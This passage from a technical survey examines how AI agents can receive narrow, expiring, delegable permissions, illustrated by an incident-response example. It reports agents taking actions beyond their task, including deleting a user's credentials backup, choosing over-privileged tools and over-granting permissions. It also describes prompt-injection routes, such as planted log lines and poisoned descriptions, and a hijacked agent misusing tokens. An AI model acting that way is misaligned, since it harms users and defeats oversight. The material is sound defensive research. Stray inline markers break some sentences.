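Birgisson and colleagues judged the trade worthwhile for the speed. They concede that efficiency and ease of adoption are the only real advantages macaroons have over SPKI/SDSI, an older system of public-key certificates.

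They outlined a way around the weakness using public keys. Each holder who narrows a token creates a new key pair, signs the narrower rights together with the new public key, and gives the recipient the new private key. A service that knows only the issuer's public key can follow the signatures from the issuer to the last holder, but cannot forge any of them. The drawback was the computation needed to create all those RSA keys.

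Biscuit, a token format from the Eclipse Foundation, has made public-key chains practical. In *AIP*, which proposes an Agent Identity Protocol, Prakash (2026) surveyed eleven kinds of existing system and found that Biscuit came closest to meeting AI agents' needs. A Biscuit token is a series of blocks, each signed with Ed25519, which produces signatures much faster than RSA. A holder can narrow the token by appending a block but cannot remove existing blocks.

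Biscuit also fixes the language of its conditions. It uses a form of Datalog, a small logic language in which a program states facts and asks whether a combination of them holds. The service supplies facts about the request, and the token contains checks on them:

```
check if host("pay-7"), operation("isolate");
check if time($t), $t < 2026-10-07T02:30:00Z;
```

Datalog can also combine facts. For example, a check could accept any host that the company's records list in the payments group, but the token's reach would then change whenever someone edited the group.

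Macaroon caveats can express any condition that the checking service can evaluate, including time limits, budgets and limits on a tool's inputs. Prakash is mistaken in saying they are too simple for this, since the running example in the 2014 paper has an expiry time and a restriction on which pieces of data a request may touch. The disadvantage of macaroons is that two services may support different conditions, whereas every Biscuit service evaluates the same language.

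### Narrowing through an OAuth server

OAuth separates the authorization server, which issues tokens, from the services that accept them. Rich Authorization Requests, a 2023 extension, lets a token carry a structured record of what it permits, such as the operation "isolate" on the host pay-7, where an ordinary OAuth token might carry only a label such as "hosts". The company can use this published standard format for the pay-7 grant, provided that the control service enforces the record.

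Macaroons differ from OAuth tokens when the agent wants to give the scheduler only the right to isolate. Under OAuth Token Exchange (2020), the agent sends its token to the authorization server, which decides whether to return a narrower one. Niyikiza (2026), in *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, objects that every delegation then depends on a working connection to that server. The exchanged token can list the earlier holders, but the list is only informational, so a service cannot use it to confirm that each step narrowed the rights.

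Because of this dependence, no agent can narrow a token if an intruder knocks out the authorization server in an emergency, and an agent that needs to delegate a job may hand over its whole token. But since the server takes part in every delegation, it can keep track of them and refuse new ones. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), a draft protocol, takes this approach. It adapts Token Exchange for AI agents, hides the underlying OAuth tokens from them, and withdraws a delegation together with everything derived from it.

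*Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026) treats this online design and an offline one as complementary. A server that monitors every step already has a record of what each holder may do, but without such a server, the token has to contain enough information for the checking service to work this out.

### Drafts for AI agents

Asor and Niyikiza have each posted a draft specification for such tokens with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Neither is a standard. Individuals can post drafts there, and a draft lapses after six months unless its author renews it. Niyikiza's current version dates from 15 June 2026 and lapses on 17 December, and Asor's dates from September 2026 and lapses on 7 March 2027. Both drafts name the standards track as their intended status, which reflects the authors' hope rather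 than a decision by the IETF. The IETF's tracker lists Niyikiza's draft as an individual submission that belongs to no publication stream. Both authors work for companies that have an interest in the result. Tenuo, Niyikiza's employer, supplies the reference implementation.

The two designs are close to each other. In Niyikiza's format, the pay-7 token would contain roughly this:

```
tool:             isolate_host
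argument:         host must equal "pay-7"
expires:          02:30
delegation limit: 1
holder's key:     (the agent's public key)
signature:        (by the issuer)
```

To delegate, the agent writes a new token for the scheduler with the same rights or fewer, includes a fingerprint of its own token, and signs the result. The scheduler presents the whole chain and signs the particular request with its own private key. The reference monitor needs only the issuer's public key. It checks every signature, confirms that each token is no broader than its parent, and checks that the last token permits the request.

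The fingerprint ties each token to one parent. Suppose the agent is handling two incidents at once and holds two tokens with similar rights. Without the fingerprint, someone could attach the scheduler's token to the wrong incident's chain, and the records would show the wrong authorization for the action.

Checking whether a token is narrower than its parent is harder in the drafts than with macaroons. A macaroon accumulates caveats that must all hold, so a new caveat can't widen it and the service never has to compare caveats. Each new token in the drafts lists its rights afresh, so the agent can write a broader list than the parent's, and the reference monitor has to catch it.

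For this comparison, Asor requires every limit in the parent to have a corresponding limit in the child that is at least as tight. If the child omits one, the reference monitor must treat the child as having no limit of that kind and refuse. It must also refuse if it does not recognize a kind of limit, because ignoring the limit would silently widen the grant.

Niyikiza says that a reference monitor that skips or botches the comparison gives no containment, and calls this the novel part of the design. The evidence that the rules are sound is still thin. An automated search found no counterexamples among cases with up to eight constraints and eight values, and formal verification is in progress. Asor's August version mentioned a set of test chains that a correct implementation must reject, including ones with widened rights, a swapped parent and an extended expiry. These tests help find faulty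 implementations but cannot show that the rules cover every case.

Both drafts also limit how many times holders can delegate, and both call the limit `del_max_depth`, but they count differently. Under Niyikiza's rules, a limit of 1 lets the agent delegate to the scheduler but stops the scheduler from delegating further. Asor counts every token in the chain, including the original, so a limit of 1 would rule out even the scheduler's token. Asor intends the two to converge. Until they do, a company that mixes them could find its agents unable to delegate during an incident.

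The March version of Niyikiza's draft used two kinds of token to separate planning from acting. A delegation token let its holder issue further tokens but not use tools, which required an execution token. The June version has one kind of token and only recommends separate keys for agents that plan and agents that act. This is simpler, but it removes a safeguard that a reference monitor could have enforced by reading the token.

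Other drafts start from ordinary OAuth tokens. *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), from authors at Alibaba, Cisco and Okta, extends the token with a verifiable record of each delegation so that auditors can trace it. That version expired on 18 September 2026.

### Parent tokens that stay valid

Within hours of Niyikiza's June announcement on the IETF's OAuth mailing list, Madden (2026) asked why the design did not use macaroons. When a holder adds a caveat to a macaroon, the recipient never sees the previous authentication code. In the new design, the recipient gets the whole chain of tokens, including the broader parent tokens, and all of them remain valid. Madden asked what would stop an agent at the end of the chain from sending a parent token back up the chain.

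Niyikiza conceded that the design lacks this property of macaroons. The parent token stays valid on purpose, since an agent that coordinates others may issue several narrow tokens and still need its own. The design instead protects each token by requiring a signature from its holder's private key, so the scheduler can read the agent's token but cannot use it.

Niyikiza's answer works as long as every agent has its own key, which the design leaves to whoever runs it. If the defender AI started several helper agents as processes on one machine, all using one key file, any helper could use any token in the chain, and narrowing the tokens would not restrict the helpers. Narrowed macaroons would still restrict them, provided the helpers could not read each other's memory.

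The drafts protect against theft in transit better than macaroons do. A thief who copies a macaroon can use it within its caveats, whereas a thief who copies one of the new tokens also needs the private key or has to replay a request that the holder has already signed. Niyikiza suggests accepting each signed request for about 60 seconds, and requires the reference monitor to keep a record of the requests it has received when the action has serious side effects. Isolation is such an action. Without that record, a replayed request would cut pay-7 off again if the engineer had reconnected it within that minute.

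Like macaroons, the drafts' tokens identify a resource by a name such as "pay-7", which the service must translate into an actual machine, whereas a reference inside one computer leads straight to the object. Niyikiza leaves the translation to the tool that carries out the action. If an intruder can change the company's list of host names so that "pay-7" points to another machine, a valid token will isolate the wrong machine.

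The formats compare as follows:

| | Who can narrow it | Who can verify it | Does it work offline? | What can a thief do with it? | How are its limits written? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macaroon | Any holder | Only a service with the root key | Yes for narrowing; third-party caveats may need a call to another service | Use it within its caveats | In any form the checking service understands |
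| Biscuit | Any holder | Anyone with the issuer's public key | Yes | Usually use it within its checks | Datalog |
| OAuth Token Exchange with Rich Authorization Requests | The authorization server, on request | Services that trust the authorization server | No for narrowing | Use it, unless an added standard ties it to a key | Structured records whose meaning each service defines |
| The Niyikiza and Asor drafts | Any holder, up to a set number of delegations | Anyone with the issuer's public key | Yes | Little without the holder's private key | Typed limits with rules for comparing them |

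For a single company with one control service, a macaroon is probably enough, and it matters little that outside parties can't verify it. Public-key tokens are worth the added complexity when an agent must act on systems that belong to different teams, suppliers or companies, none of which should be able to forge the others' grants.

### Proposals built for agents, and what they measured

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, treats delegation as a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability as well as a task. It argues that tasks with irreversible effects need stricter controls than those with reversible effects. Isolating pay-7 is reversible, apart from the payments that fail meanwhile. According to Prakash, the paper proposes delegation capability tokens, which build on macaroons, but provides no protocol or implementation.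 Nobody can yet measure how well the proposal works.

Tomašev and colleagues also worry that agents in a long chain will pass on instructions without questioning them, so a small early misunderstanding spreads down the chain. A token does not prevent this. Niyikiza adds that a compromised agent in the middle can narrow a token in ways that serve the attacker. For example, if an intruder had influenced the defender AI, the AI could give the scheduler a token that expired just before the batch of payments cleared. Every check would pass, but nobody would isolate pay-7.

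Prakash built and measured a protocol, AIP, that uses a simple signed token when one agent calls one tool and a Biscuit token when agents delegate to each other. The person or system that starts the task writes the Biscuit token's first block, which sets the permitted operations, a budget, an expiry time and a limit on delegation. Each agent that delegates appends a signed block that narrows the rights and states the purpose. When the work finishes, the agent that did it can append a record of the result and the cost.

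For pay-7, the engineer could later read one token that showed who authorized the isolation, that the defender AI passed the job to the scheduler, and why. This partly addresses Saltzer and Schroeder's worry about accountability in ticket-based systems. The final record is weaker evidence because the agent that did the work writes it.

Prakash's timings weaken the old objection that public keys are slow. A Rust implementation verified a simple token in 0.049 milliseconds, and a Python one took 0.189. Each delegation added 340 to 380 bytes to a Biscuit-based token, and verification stayed under a millisecond after five delegations. In a test with several agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model, AIP added 2.35 milliseconds, or 0.086 percent of the total time. Nearly all the rest was presumably spent running the model, so speed is no reason to choose broad grants.

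Prakash also tried 600 attacks on the protocol, in six categories, and it rejected all of them. Two of the categories, attempts to delegate too many times and attempts to evade the audit record, were caught only by the chained tokens. The result is encouraging but narrow, because Prakash designed both the protocol and the attacks, and a check that follows fixed rules should reject every attack that its rules describe. The tests show that the software follows its rules, but not that an agent with a valid token will use it well.

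A token also protects only a service that checks it. Prakash cites a 2025 scan by the security company Knostic of about 2,000 servers that used the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI agents to tools. None required callers to prove who they were. The protocol has since added OAuth as an option, but a server that skips the check will isolate pay-8 for anyone who asks, whatever limits the agent's token contains.

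## Fitting a grant to one task and one resource

A token can carry any limits its issuer writes into it, but someone has to choose them. For the 02:00 alert, that means turning "pay-7 is sending data to an unknown address" into three rights on one host and one key for 30 minutes. Later checks won't catch a mistake at this step, because the control service enforces the grant as written, even if its limits were badly chosen.

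### The pay-7 grant as a tuple

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, describe a reference monitor for AI agents in which the agent proposes a call and a policy engine decides whether to issue a signed, short-lived token for it. Each token binds one agent to one action on one resource. Leaving out record-keeping and policy conditions, a grant that its holder can delegate has six parts:

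```
(agent, action, resource, expiry, call budget, redelegation depth)
```

The call budget is the number of times the holder may use the right. The redelegation depth limits further handovers, counted as in Niyikiza's draft. Since each token covers one action on one resource, the defender AI needs three:

```
G1 = (defender, read,    pay-7/logs,    02:30, 40, 1)
G2 = (defender, isolate, pay-7,         02:30,  1, 1)
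G3 = (defender, revoke,  payments-key,  02:30,  1, 0)
```

The budget on G2 adds protection that a time limit alone would not. If the engineer decides at 02:15 that the agent was wrong and reconnects pay-7, the agent cannot disconnect it again because it has already used its one call. The drawback is that if the engineer is mistaken, the agent must ask for a new grant.

When the agent delegates, the child grant (marked with a prime) must satisfy five conditions against its parent:

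```
action'   = action
resource' = resource
budget'   ≤ budget
expiry'   ≤ expiry
depth'    < depth
```

Suppose the agent tries to delegate G2 to the scheduler in two ways:

```
C1 = (scheduler, isolate, pay-7, 02:10, 1, 0)    passes
C2 = (scheduler, isolate, pay-8, 02:10, 1, 0)    fails
```

C1 expires earlier than G2, allows no more calls and cannot be delegated any further than G2 can. C2 meets four of the conditions but fails because it names a different host. If every child is no broader than its parent, the last grant in a chain is no broader than the first. The chain must also end, because the remaining delegation depth falls with each grant.

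Requiring parent and child grants to name the same resource makes the comparison trivial, but it also rules out some useful narrowing. An agent with a grant for every payments host could not delegate access to pay-7 alone. *MasDrift* (2026), a benchmark of whether limits still hold as agents hand work to each other, uses a more general rule. A child policy is valid if, for every tool, its scope is no wider than its parent's and it requires at least as much approval. Under that rule, a grant for pay-7 is a valid child of a grant for all payments hosts, provided the reference monitor has a reliable list of those hosts.

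Both rules compare each child only with its parent, so they don't limit what several children can do together. An agent allowed 40 log reads could grant 40 to each of five helpers, and every grant would pass. The helpers could then make 200 reads in total unless the gateway also counted all their calls against one shared limit. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Dolabehera Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and identifies aggregation bounds, which limit what permitted actions can add up to, as one of the two main gaps in current designs.

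Narrow child grants confine a compromised sub-agent. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) simulated 2,000 delegations in an environment with 8,100 possible combinations of tool and resource. A hijacked sub-agent that shared its parent's bearer token could reach all 8,100. With a narrowed grant, it could reach only the combinations its sub-task required, 1.5 on average. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product of this kind, but the larger limitation is that each simulated sub-task was already defined as a set of permitted actions, so the simulation did not cover how to work out which rights a task needs.

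### Why a machine cannot check a purpose

A program can compare one host name with another, or 02:10 with 02:30, but it has no comparable way to tell whether isolating pay-7 is part of "dealing with the alert". AgentCap's tokens do include a field for the agent's declared intent, and the policy engine refuses a token if that intent is not on a list of permitted purposes for the action. But the AI model supplies the declaration, so an agent that an intruder had persuaded to isolate pay-7 at the worst moment would give the same purpose as one acting properly. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao use the field to stop an agent from obtaining a token for one purpose and using it for another, not as evidence of good intent.

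AgentCap's other check is more informative because it concerns where a value came from. The policy author marks some sources as trusted, such as the user's instructions, and others as untrusted, such as free text that a tool returns. The engine rejects a sensitive argument that appears only in untrusted text. This would stop the agent from acting on the planted log line about pay-8 even if the policy let it isolate any host. It would also stop the agent if the line were genuine and the intruder had moved to pay-8.

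It is harder to determine whether a task needs a right, and researchers who want to measure excess permissions have had to define need. In *SkillScope*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agent skills, packages of instructions and scripts that people download to extend an AI agent. They call an action over-privileged for a given request if the request does not authorize the action or if the agent could complete the request without it. To test necessity, they run the task once normally and once with the action disabled, then ask a language model whether the second run still does what the user wanted.

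One skill in the study, "deep-work", tracks a user's work sessions. When the user asked only for a graph of the last seven days, the skill also instructed the agent to send the report to a Telegram account and to collect network settings and command history. Sending the report might be fine if the user had asked to share it, so a scan that only labels skills as safe or malicious misses the problem.

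Wu and colleagues examined 68,312 skills from public marketplaces and confirmed over-privileged actions in 6,590, or almost 10 percent. They checked a sample of these by hand and agreed with about 94 percent. Of the 16,743 requests they generated, 7,033 (42 percent) triggered an over-privileged action. This rate is not an estimate for everyday use, because they generated requests only for paths that led to an action they already suspected was over-privileged.

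GPT-5.1 judged the cases fairly reliably, agreeing with human labels in 91 percent of a labeled set, while the weakest of the four models tested agreed in 80 percent. But the method requires running a task twice, and nobody can repeat an intrusion to see whether it would have ended as well without isolating pay-7.

Wu and colleagues also rewrote the skills so that each excess action ran only when the request called for it. Triggered cases fell from 472 to 54, and the skills still completed every legitimate task in the test. Some of the remaining cases occurred because the agent overlooked the new condition, which was partly an instruction for it to read. A reference monitor would not overlook the condition, but it would need it in a form that a program can evaluate.

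### Templates and people

The simplest translator is a fixed template. For an alert about data leaving a host, the company's template could grant permission to read logs, isolate the host and revoke one key. A program would fill in the host and the key from the alert. The company can review the template during working hours, and filling it in at 02:00 takes no judgment.

AgentCap's policies are written in advance in much the same way, and an analysis tool checks them for mistakes before deployment. In a customer-service policy with eight rights, the tool found that no agent could ever obtain the right to delete a customer, because the rules on prerequisite rights conflicted with the rules on which rights an agent may not hold together. Without such a check, a similar error in an emergency template would be discovered during an emergency.

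Under-grants cause an additional problem in AgentCap because each refusal lowers the agent's trust score. At the default settings, an agent loses its rights to change anything after two refusals in a row, and all its rights after three. This helps against an agent that an intruder has hijacked and is using to probe for gaps. But if a template omitted a right that the defender AI needed, the defender AI could lose all its rights during the incident by repeatedly asking for the missing one.

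AWS's method derives such templates from a recorded rehearsal, but *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) points out, in a different setting, that a record of a successful run shows which resources an agent used, not which it needed. If a responder opened six hosts' logs during the rehearsal out of habit, the template will include all six. The company can repeat a rehearsal, unlike a real incident, so it could apply Wu and colleagues' test by removing one right at a time and checking whether the playbook still works.

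The on-call engineer can also write the grant herself. She can account for facts that no template anticipated, but she is tired and in a hurry, and a broad grant takes less thought than a narrow one. There is little evidence on how well people do this. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reviewed work on enforcing limits on coding agents and found that every enforcement paper assumed the policy was correct and its author trustworthy. None studied an author who grants too much under time pressure because a narrower grant is more work.

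*Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), by the independent researcher Halil Burak Noyan, provides some indirect evidence. A language model and a human each decided which permissions 60 office tasks needed. They disagreed on 20 decisions, and a review found the human wrong on 10 of them. The corrections were concentrated on high-risk permissions. Nobody was waiting for those answers, so an engineer would probably do worse during an incident.

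### Noyan's classifier

A classifier is a program that reads a task description and predicts which rights the task needs. The fullest published measurement of this approach is Noyan's *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), which uses 600 office tasks that a language model wrote for an invented company with six departments. Each task is labeled with the minimum it needs from a set of 15 permissions, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company. Noyan used 500 tasks for training and 100 for testing.

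The design grants a permission only if the employee's department allows it, the classifier predicts that the task needs it, and no rule forbids combining it with the other permissions granted.

Noyan compared two classifiers. RoBERTa-large is a small language model with 355 million parameters, which Noyan trained on the 500 tasks in about 14 minutes. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a much larger general-purpose model from Anthropic. Noyan gave it a list of the permissions and six worked examples. Each model outputs a confidence score for whether a task needs each permission, and the gate grants the permission if the score passes a threshold, which is higher for riskier permissions.

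At the settings Noyan used for the main comparison, RoBERTa-large over-granted on 23 percent of the test tasks, allowing at least one permission the task did not need. It under-granted on 21 percent, withholding at least one permission the task did need. Claude Haiku over-granted on 42 percent and under-granted on 11 percent. During an incident, a defender worries both about a hijacked agent, which would favor RoBERTa-large, and about getting the work finished, which would favor Claude Haiku.

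Before running the tests, Noyan set a standard for using the system to block requests in a real company. It had to under-grant on fewer than 10 percent of tasks, with a precision of at least 0.90. Precision is the share of granted permissions that tasks actually needed, averaged here over the 15 permissions. No setting met both conditions:

| Classifier and setting | Tasks under-granted | Precision |
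|---|---|---|
| Noyan's standard | under 10% | at least 0.90 |
| RoBERTa-large, main comparison | 21% | 0.897 |
| RoBERTa-large, Noyan's recommended setting | 21% | 0.915 |
| RoBERTa-large, strictest | 27% | 0.941 |
| RoBERTa-large, with a fixed list of allowed recipients for outside email | 18% | 0.940 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, main comparison | 11% | 0.842 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, strictest | 22% | 0.895 |
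| Claude Haiku 4.5, loosest | 10% | 0.697 |

Using a fixed list instead of the classifier for one troublesome permission helped more than any change of threshold, but it still left under-grants at nearly twice the limit. The remaining under-grants were spread almost evenly over twelve permissions, so no other single fix would remove them.

For the paper's main result, Noyan weighted each permission 1, 2 or 3 by risk and measured how much of the total weight, or exposure, each mechanism removed compared with giving every task all 15 permissions. Department limits alone removed 27.9 percent, and adding the classifier raised this to 84.4 percent. Department limits are closer to what companies do now, and the classifier removed 78.3 percent of the exposure that remained under them. This is good evidence that roles give office tasks far more permissions than they need.

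The 84.4 percent is less impressive as a measure of accuracy because it counts every right the system removed, including those it should have granted. A gate that refused everything would score 100 percent. Noyan's figures imply that a gate that granted exactly what each task needed would have scored no more than about 86 percent. The classifier alone scored 84.2, and the last 0.2 points came from two tasks where the department limits removed a permission the classifier had correctly granted. Noyan acknowledges this and says readers should consider the score together with the under-grant rate, which the department limits raised from 21 to 23 percent.

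The rules against dangerous combinations of permissions had no effect behind the trained classifier, because it never granted a forbidden pair. When Noyan removed the classifier to simulate a bypass, the rules cut exposure by 11.5 to 13.6 percent in three departments and blocked 6 to 31 percent of those departments' legitimate tasks. In the security department they blocked 22 percent. One rule removes web access from any agent that can also read a database, and the security role includes both, so tasks lost web access even if they never read the database. Noyan suggests enforcing such rules only when an agent tries to use the second permission, but has not tested this.

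Unlike in the pay-7 alert, the permissions in Noyan's experiment specify a kind of action but not a resource, so an agent with permission to read a database can read any database its credentials open. The classifier therefore fits the grant to one task but not to one resource. Noyan thinks the missing resource limit explains much of the remaining error. Reading a database accounted for 34 percent of the risk-weighted over-granting, and the paper proposes splitting that permission by the sensitivity of the data.

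The tasks were also ordinary office work with complete descriptions. Nobody has tested the classifier on an incident, where the first description is often incomplete or wrong. The training and test tasks came from the same six departments, so the model may partly have learned what each department usually does. A scheme that requires the most confidence for the riskiest rights would be least likely to grant isolation and key revocation, the rights a defender needs most.

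Another weakness is that an attacker may be able to influence the text the classifier reads. Noyan writes that it "will faithfully over-grant on a poisoned description." If the pay-7 alert quotes a suspicious log entry that the intruder wrote, the intruder has supplied part of the classifier's input. The department limits would still apply, but they leave 72 percent of the weighted exposure in place. All 600 tasks were legitimate, so the study gives no estimate of how often such an attack would succeed.

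### Policies written by a language model

A classifier can only choose from the permissions on its list. A language model can write a full policy that specifies particular hosts, times and limits on a tool's inputs, but it can get any or all of these details wrong.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao compared their hand-written policies with Progent, a system in which the agent's own model generates a policy at run time. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel, messaging and office tasks in which planted text tries to redirect the agent. With no attack, a GPT-4o agent completed 78.35 percent of the tasks under the hand-written policies and 68.04 percent under Progent's. Under attack, it completed 74.88 and 59.64 percent. Progent's policies often restricted a tool to the values the model expected from the task, so legitimate calls with other values failed.

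The hand-written policies also stopped more attacks. They cut the attack success rate from 45.63 to 5.09 percent on GPT-4o and from 33.23 percent to zero on GPT-5.4. Most kinds of attack that still worked on GPT-4o exploited gaps in the policy, such as an argument that nobody had marked as sensitive. But these results favor the human author, because Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote each policy after reading descriptions of the tasks the agent would perform. Nobody has such a description of a future intrusion. They also ran each condition only once.

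A different method derives the permitted calls from the wording of the request. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) tested it on 100 tasks and 634 malicious calls adapted from AgentDojo. Many of the original requests were too vague for this to work. One mentioned the "necessary" channels without specifying which. The researchers had to add the missing details to such requests, and they kept the vague versions to confirm that the system would block calls based on them. Blocking is the right response to a vague office request, but "Deal with the alert on pay-7" is vague because the agent has been asked to find the missing details.

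Vague requests also make models grant too much access. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) describes an evaluation of ten frontier models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, that found substantial over-privilege. Errors increased when requests were incomplete, loosely defined or worded for convenience.

The same problem appears when one agent divides work among others, as the defender AI does with the scheduler. *ClawArena-Team* (2026) tested twelve models on 41 scenarios in which a managing agent had to assign tools and files to its helpers. No model reached 50 percent precision on file access, so more than half of the file access each model granted was unnecessary. Price was a poor guide to quality, since the cost of running the models varied more than a hundredfold while their overall management scores varied less than fourfold.

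Training can improve how models scope grants. *From Procedures to Permissions* starts from agent skills because their written procedures state which tools and files each step requires. The researchers turned skills into tasks with step-by-step procedures, had a model carry out the tasks while delegating some steps, and kept the 2,871 of 4,413 runs that passed a second check. They then trained smaller models on those runs with the procedures removed, so the models had to work out the right grants from the task itself.

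On the ClawArena-Team scenarios, the larger of the two trained models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, improved from 35.4 to 59.5 percent precision on files and from 59.9 to 73.3 percent on tools. It also completed more tasks with these narrower grants, 56.6 percent against 45.0. Training the same model on general data about tool use or cooperation between agents made its file grants less precise. A company's incident playbooks are written procedures too and could supply similar training material, but the study did not include incidents. Even after training, about two in five of the file permissions the model granted were unnecessary.

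An agent that holds several tools may choose a more powerful one than it needs. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) found this across a wide range of models, including agents that switched to a more privileged tool after a weaker one failed temporarily. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) ran the same 544 scenarios on eight models and added each tool's privilege level to its description. Over-privileged choices fell by up to 19.3 percentage points, which halved the rate for that model. On most models, however, the labels mainly delayed the switch until the agent had tried the ordinary tools. Leaving an administrator's shell out of the grant would keep the agent from using it if `isolate` timed out on pay-7, while a label on the shell probably would not.

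Users add to the difficulty because they rarely list what is off limits. In an example from *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), a user asks four coding agents to tidy a folder of five files, two of which are rubbish. Three of the four also deleted a backup of the user's credentials. To catch such cases, some developers put another classifier in front of the agent's individual actions. Anthropic's version missed 17 percent of 52 overeager actions, or about nine, according to *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning*. The classifier is a useful second check, but it would be a poor substitute for a grant that excludes the credentials file.

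### Medical emergencies

Noyan's classifier and the language models all start from a written description, while *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (Muslim and Grégoire, 2026) starts from measurements. It covers cases where a patient cannot consent and a clinician needs the patient's records immediately. Hospitals usually handle these cases with break-glass access to the whole record.

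1. The clinician signs in, identifies the patient by a biometric such as a fingerprint, and attaches sensors that report readings such as heart rate, blood oxygen and blood pressure.
2. Fixed rules determine from the readings which emergency states apply, such as hypoxia (too little oxygen) or cardiac arrest. More than one can apply at once.
3. A fixed table links each state to tags on the episodes of care in the patient's record.
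4. A separate authority checks the request and signs a token that names the clinician, the patient, the permitted tags and a time limit.
5. The record system returns only the episodes that carry at least one of those tags and logs the use of the token.

Muslim and Grégoire simulated six emergencies with synthetic records. With 500 items in the record, the system withheld between 78 percent of the items (for trauma) and 93 percent (for hypoglycemia, or low blood sugar). With 1,000 items, it withheld between 85.4 and 95.5 percent. These figures have the same flaw as Noyan's exposure score, because they count every withheld item as a success for privacy, including any that the clinician needed. For example, if a penicillin allergy appeared only in an episode tagged for a skin complaint, a clinician treating a trauma patient would not see it. Muslim and Grégoire did not ask clinicians to judge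 what the system left out.

Still, the approach is more plausible in medicine than in network defense. The list of emergency states is short and changes slowly, and doctors largely agree about which parts of a patient's history matter in each. The resource is known in advance because the emergency concerns one patient with one record. The grant only allows reading, so a table that is slightly too generous reveals a little more private information than necessary but does not shut anything down. A clinician who finds the summary inadequate can also examine the patient and treat what she sees.

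For pay-7, the company could build the same chain from alert to incident type to template, with an unusual volume of outgoing data in place of low blood oxygen. But the templates would have to allow actions that interrupt payments, and the alert may not identify every machine they should cover. The readings are also less trustworthy than a heart monitor's, because an intruder who controls pay-7 can alter what the host reports and so influence which template the company's system selects.

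## Limiting a grant in time and withdrawing it

The pay-7 grant ends at 02:30, whether a template, an engineer or a model chose its other limits. From then on the control service refuses the agent's requests, but the expiry does not undo what the agent has already done. The agent still has the log lines it read, and pay-7 stays cut off until someone with the right to reconnect it does so.

The deadline doesn't depend on how the work is going, so a token can outlast its task or expire in the middle of it, as Surapani and colleagues point out. If the agent has finished by 02:04, the remaining 26 minutes are useful only to someone who takes over the agent. Parakhin (2026) calculates in *The Bureaucracy of Speed* that even a 60-second delay in withdrawing access, which hardly matters with a human user, allows about 6,000 unauthorized calls from a program that makes 100 a second.

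### Counting uses

Call budgets restrain a fast agent better than a time limit does. The budgets on the agent's three grants total 42 calls, so a hijacked agent could make no more than that, however fast it worked.

A token cannot show how many times it has been used, because every copy is identical. The control service has to keep the count in a record that survives a restart. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) describes such a record, which holds the approved action, the approver's confirmation, the number of uses and the start and end times. A second request based on the same confirmation returns the existing record, even from a different session. So if the isolation request times out and the agent retries, one approval from the engineer still allows only one isolation.

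*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) limits a grant by the number of protected actions instead of by time. A grant limited only this way would stay open for as long as the agent left it unused, so an emergency grant also needs a deadline.

### Clocks and leases

The agent gains nothing by changing its own clock, because the control service uses a separate one. But logs, host isolation and keys may belong to three systems, each with its own clock. If the log store's clock runs four minutes slow, the agent can read logs until 02:34. If the log service runs on pay-7, the intruder may be able to set the clock that the service uses.

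The company can also issue the grant as a series of short grants. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, define a lease as a contract that gives its holder specified rights over property for a limited period. They designed leases for workstations that keep local copies of files from a shared server. While a workstation holds a lease on a file, the server cannot change the file without the workstation's consent. If the workstation crashes, the server waits for the lease to expire and then changes the file. The lease expires without either machine having to send a message.

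The holder gets slightly less time than the server grants:

```
usable term = max(0, granted term − message delay − clock allowance)
```

A one-minute lease gives its holder 57.5 seconds of use, after subtracting half a second for message delay and two seconds for differences between clocks. Some clock errors only cause extra renewals. A server clock that runs fast or a holder's clock that runs slow is dangerous, because the holder keeps using the lease after it has expired on the server. For pay-7, the equivalent error is a control service clock that is behind the issuer's.

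Short leases can add little server traffic. In Gray and Cheriton's model of a file system, a ten-second lease reduced the traffic for keeping copies consistent to 10 percent of the amount needed to check every access. Total server traffic was 4.5 percent higher than with leases that never expired. These figures come from one 1989 workload with a single client, and an agent may use its rights in a very different pattern.

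*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) applies leases to agents. In its settings, a read right lasts at most 60 minutes and a write right at most 20, and the issuer withdraws each right when its lease expires. Holding a right also uses up a budget, and when the budget reaches zero, the issuer withdraws all of the agent's extra rights. The agent therefore has a reason to give rights back early. An agent under an intruder's control may not do so, but the issuer can enforce the lease and the budget without the agent's cooperation.

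### Half an hour, or a minute at a time

Suppose the control service checks the pay-7 token offline, using only the token and a key it already holds. If the engineer decides at 02:05 that someone has hijacked the agent, the token still works until 02:30. In the worst case, the engineer tries to withdraw the token just after 02:00 and it keeps working for almost the full half hour.

With one-minute leases, the issuer can withdraw the grant by refusing the next renewal, and the agent loses its rights within a minute, plus any difference between the clocks. Covering 30 minutes takes a first lease and 29 renewals. Renewing at the last moment risks a gap, so the agent might renew 15 seconds early, which takes 39 renewals. The issuer can renew all three rights in one message, as Gray and Cheriton advise for leases on several files.

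The control service could instead ask a revocation service about every request. For the pay-7 grant, that means at most 42 checks.

| | One 30-minute token | One-minute leases | Online check on every request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest time a withdrawn grant stays usable | Almost 30 minutes | About 1 minute | Only the gap between check and action |
| Renewals | None | 29, or 39 if 15 seconds early | None |
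| If the issuing or checking service fails at 02:05 | The agent can work until 02:30 | The agent loses its rights by 02:06 | The agent loses its rights at once |

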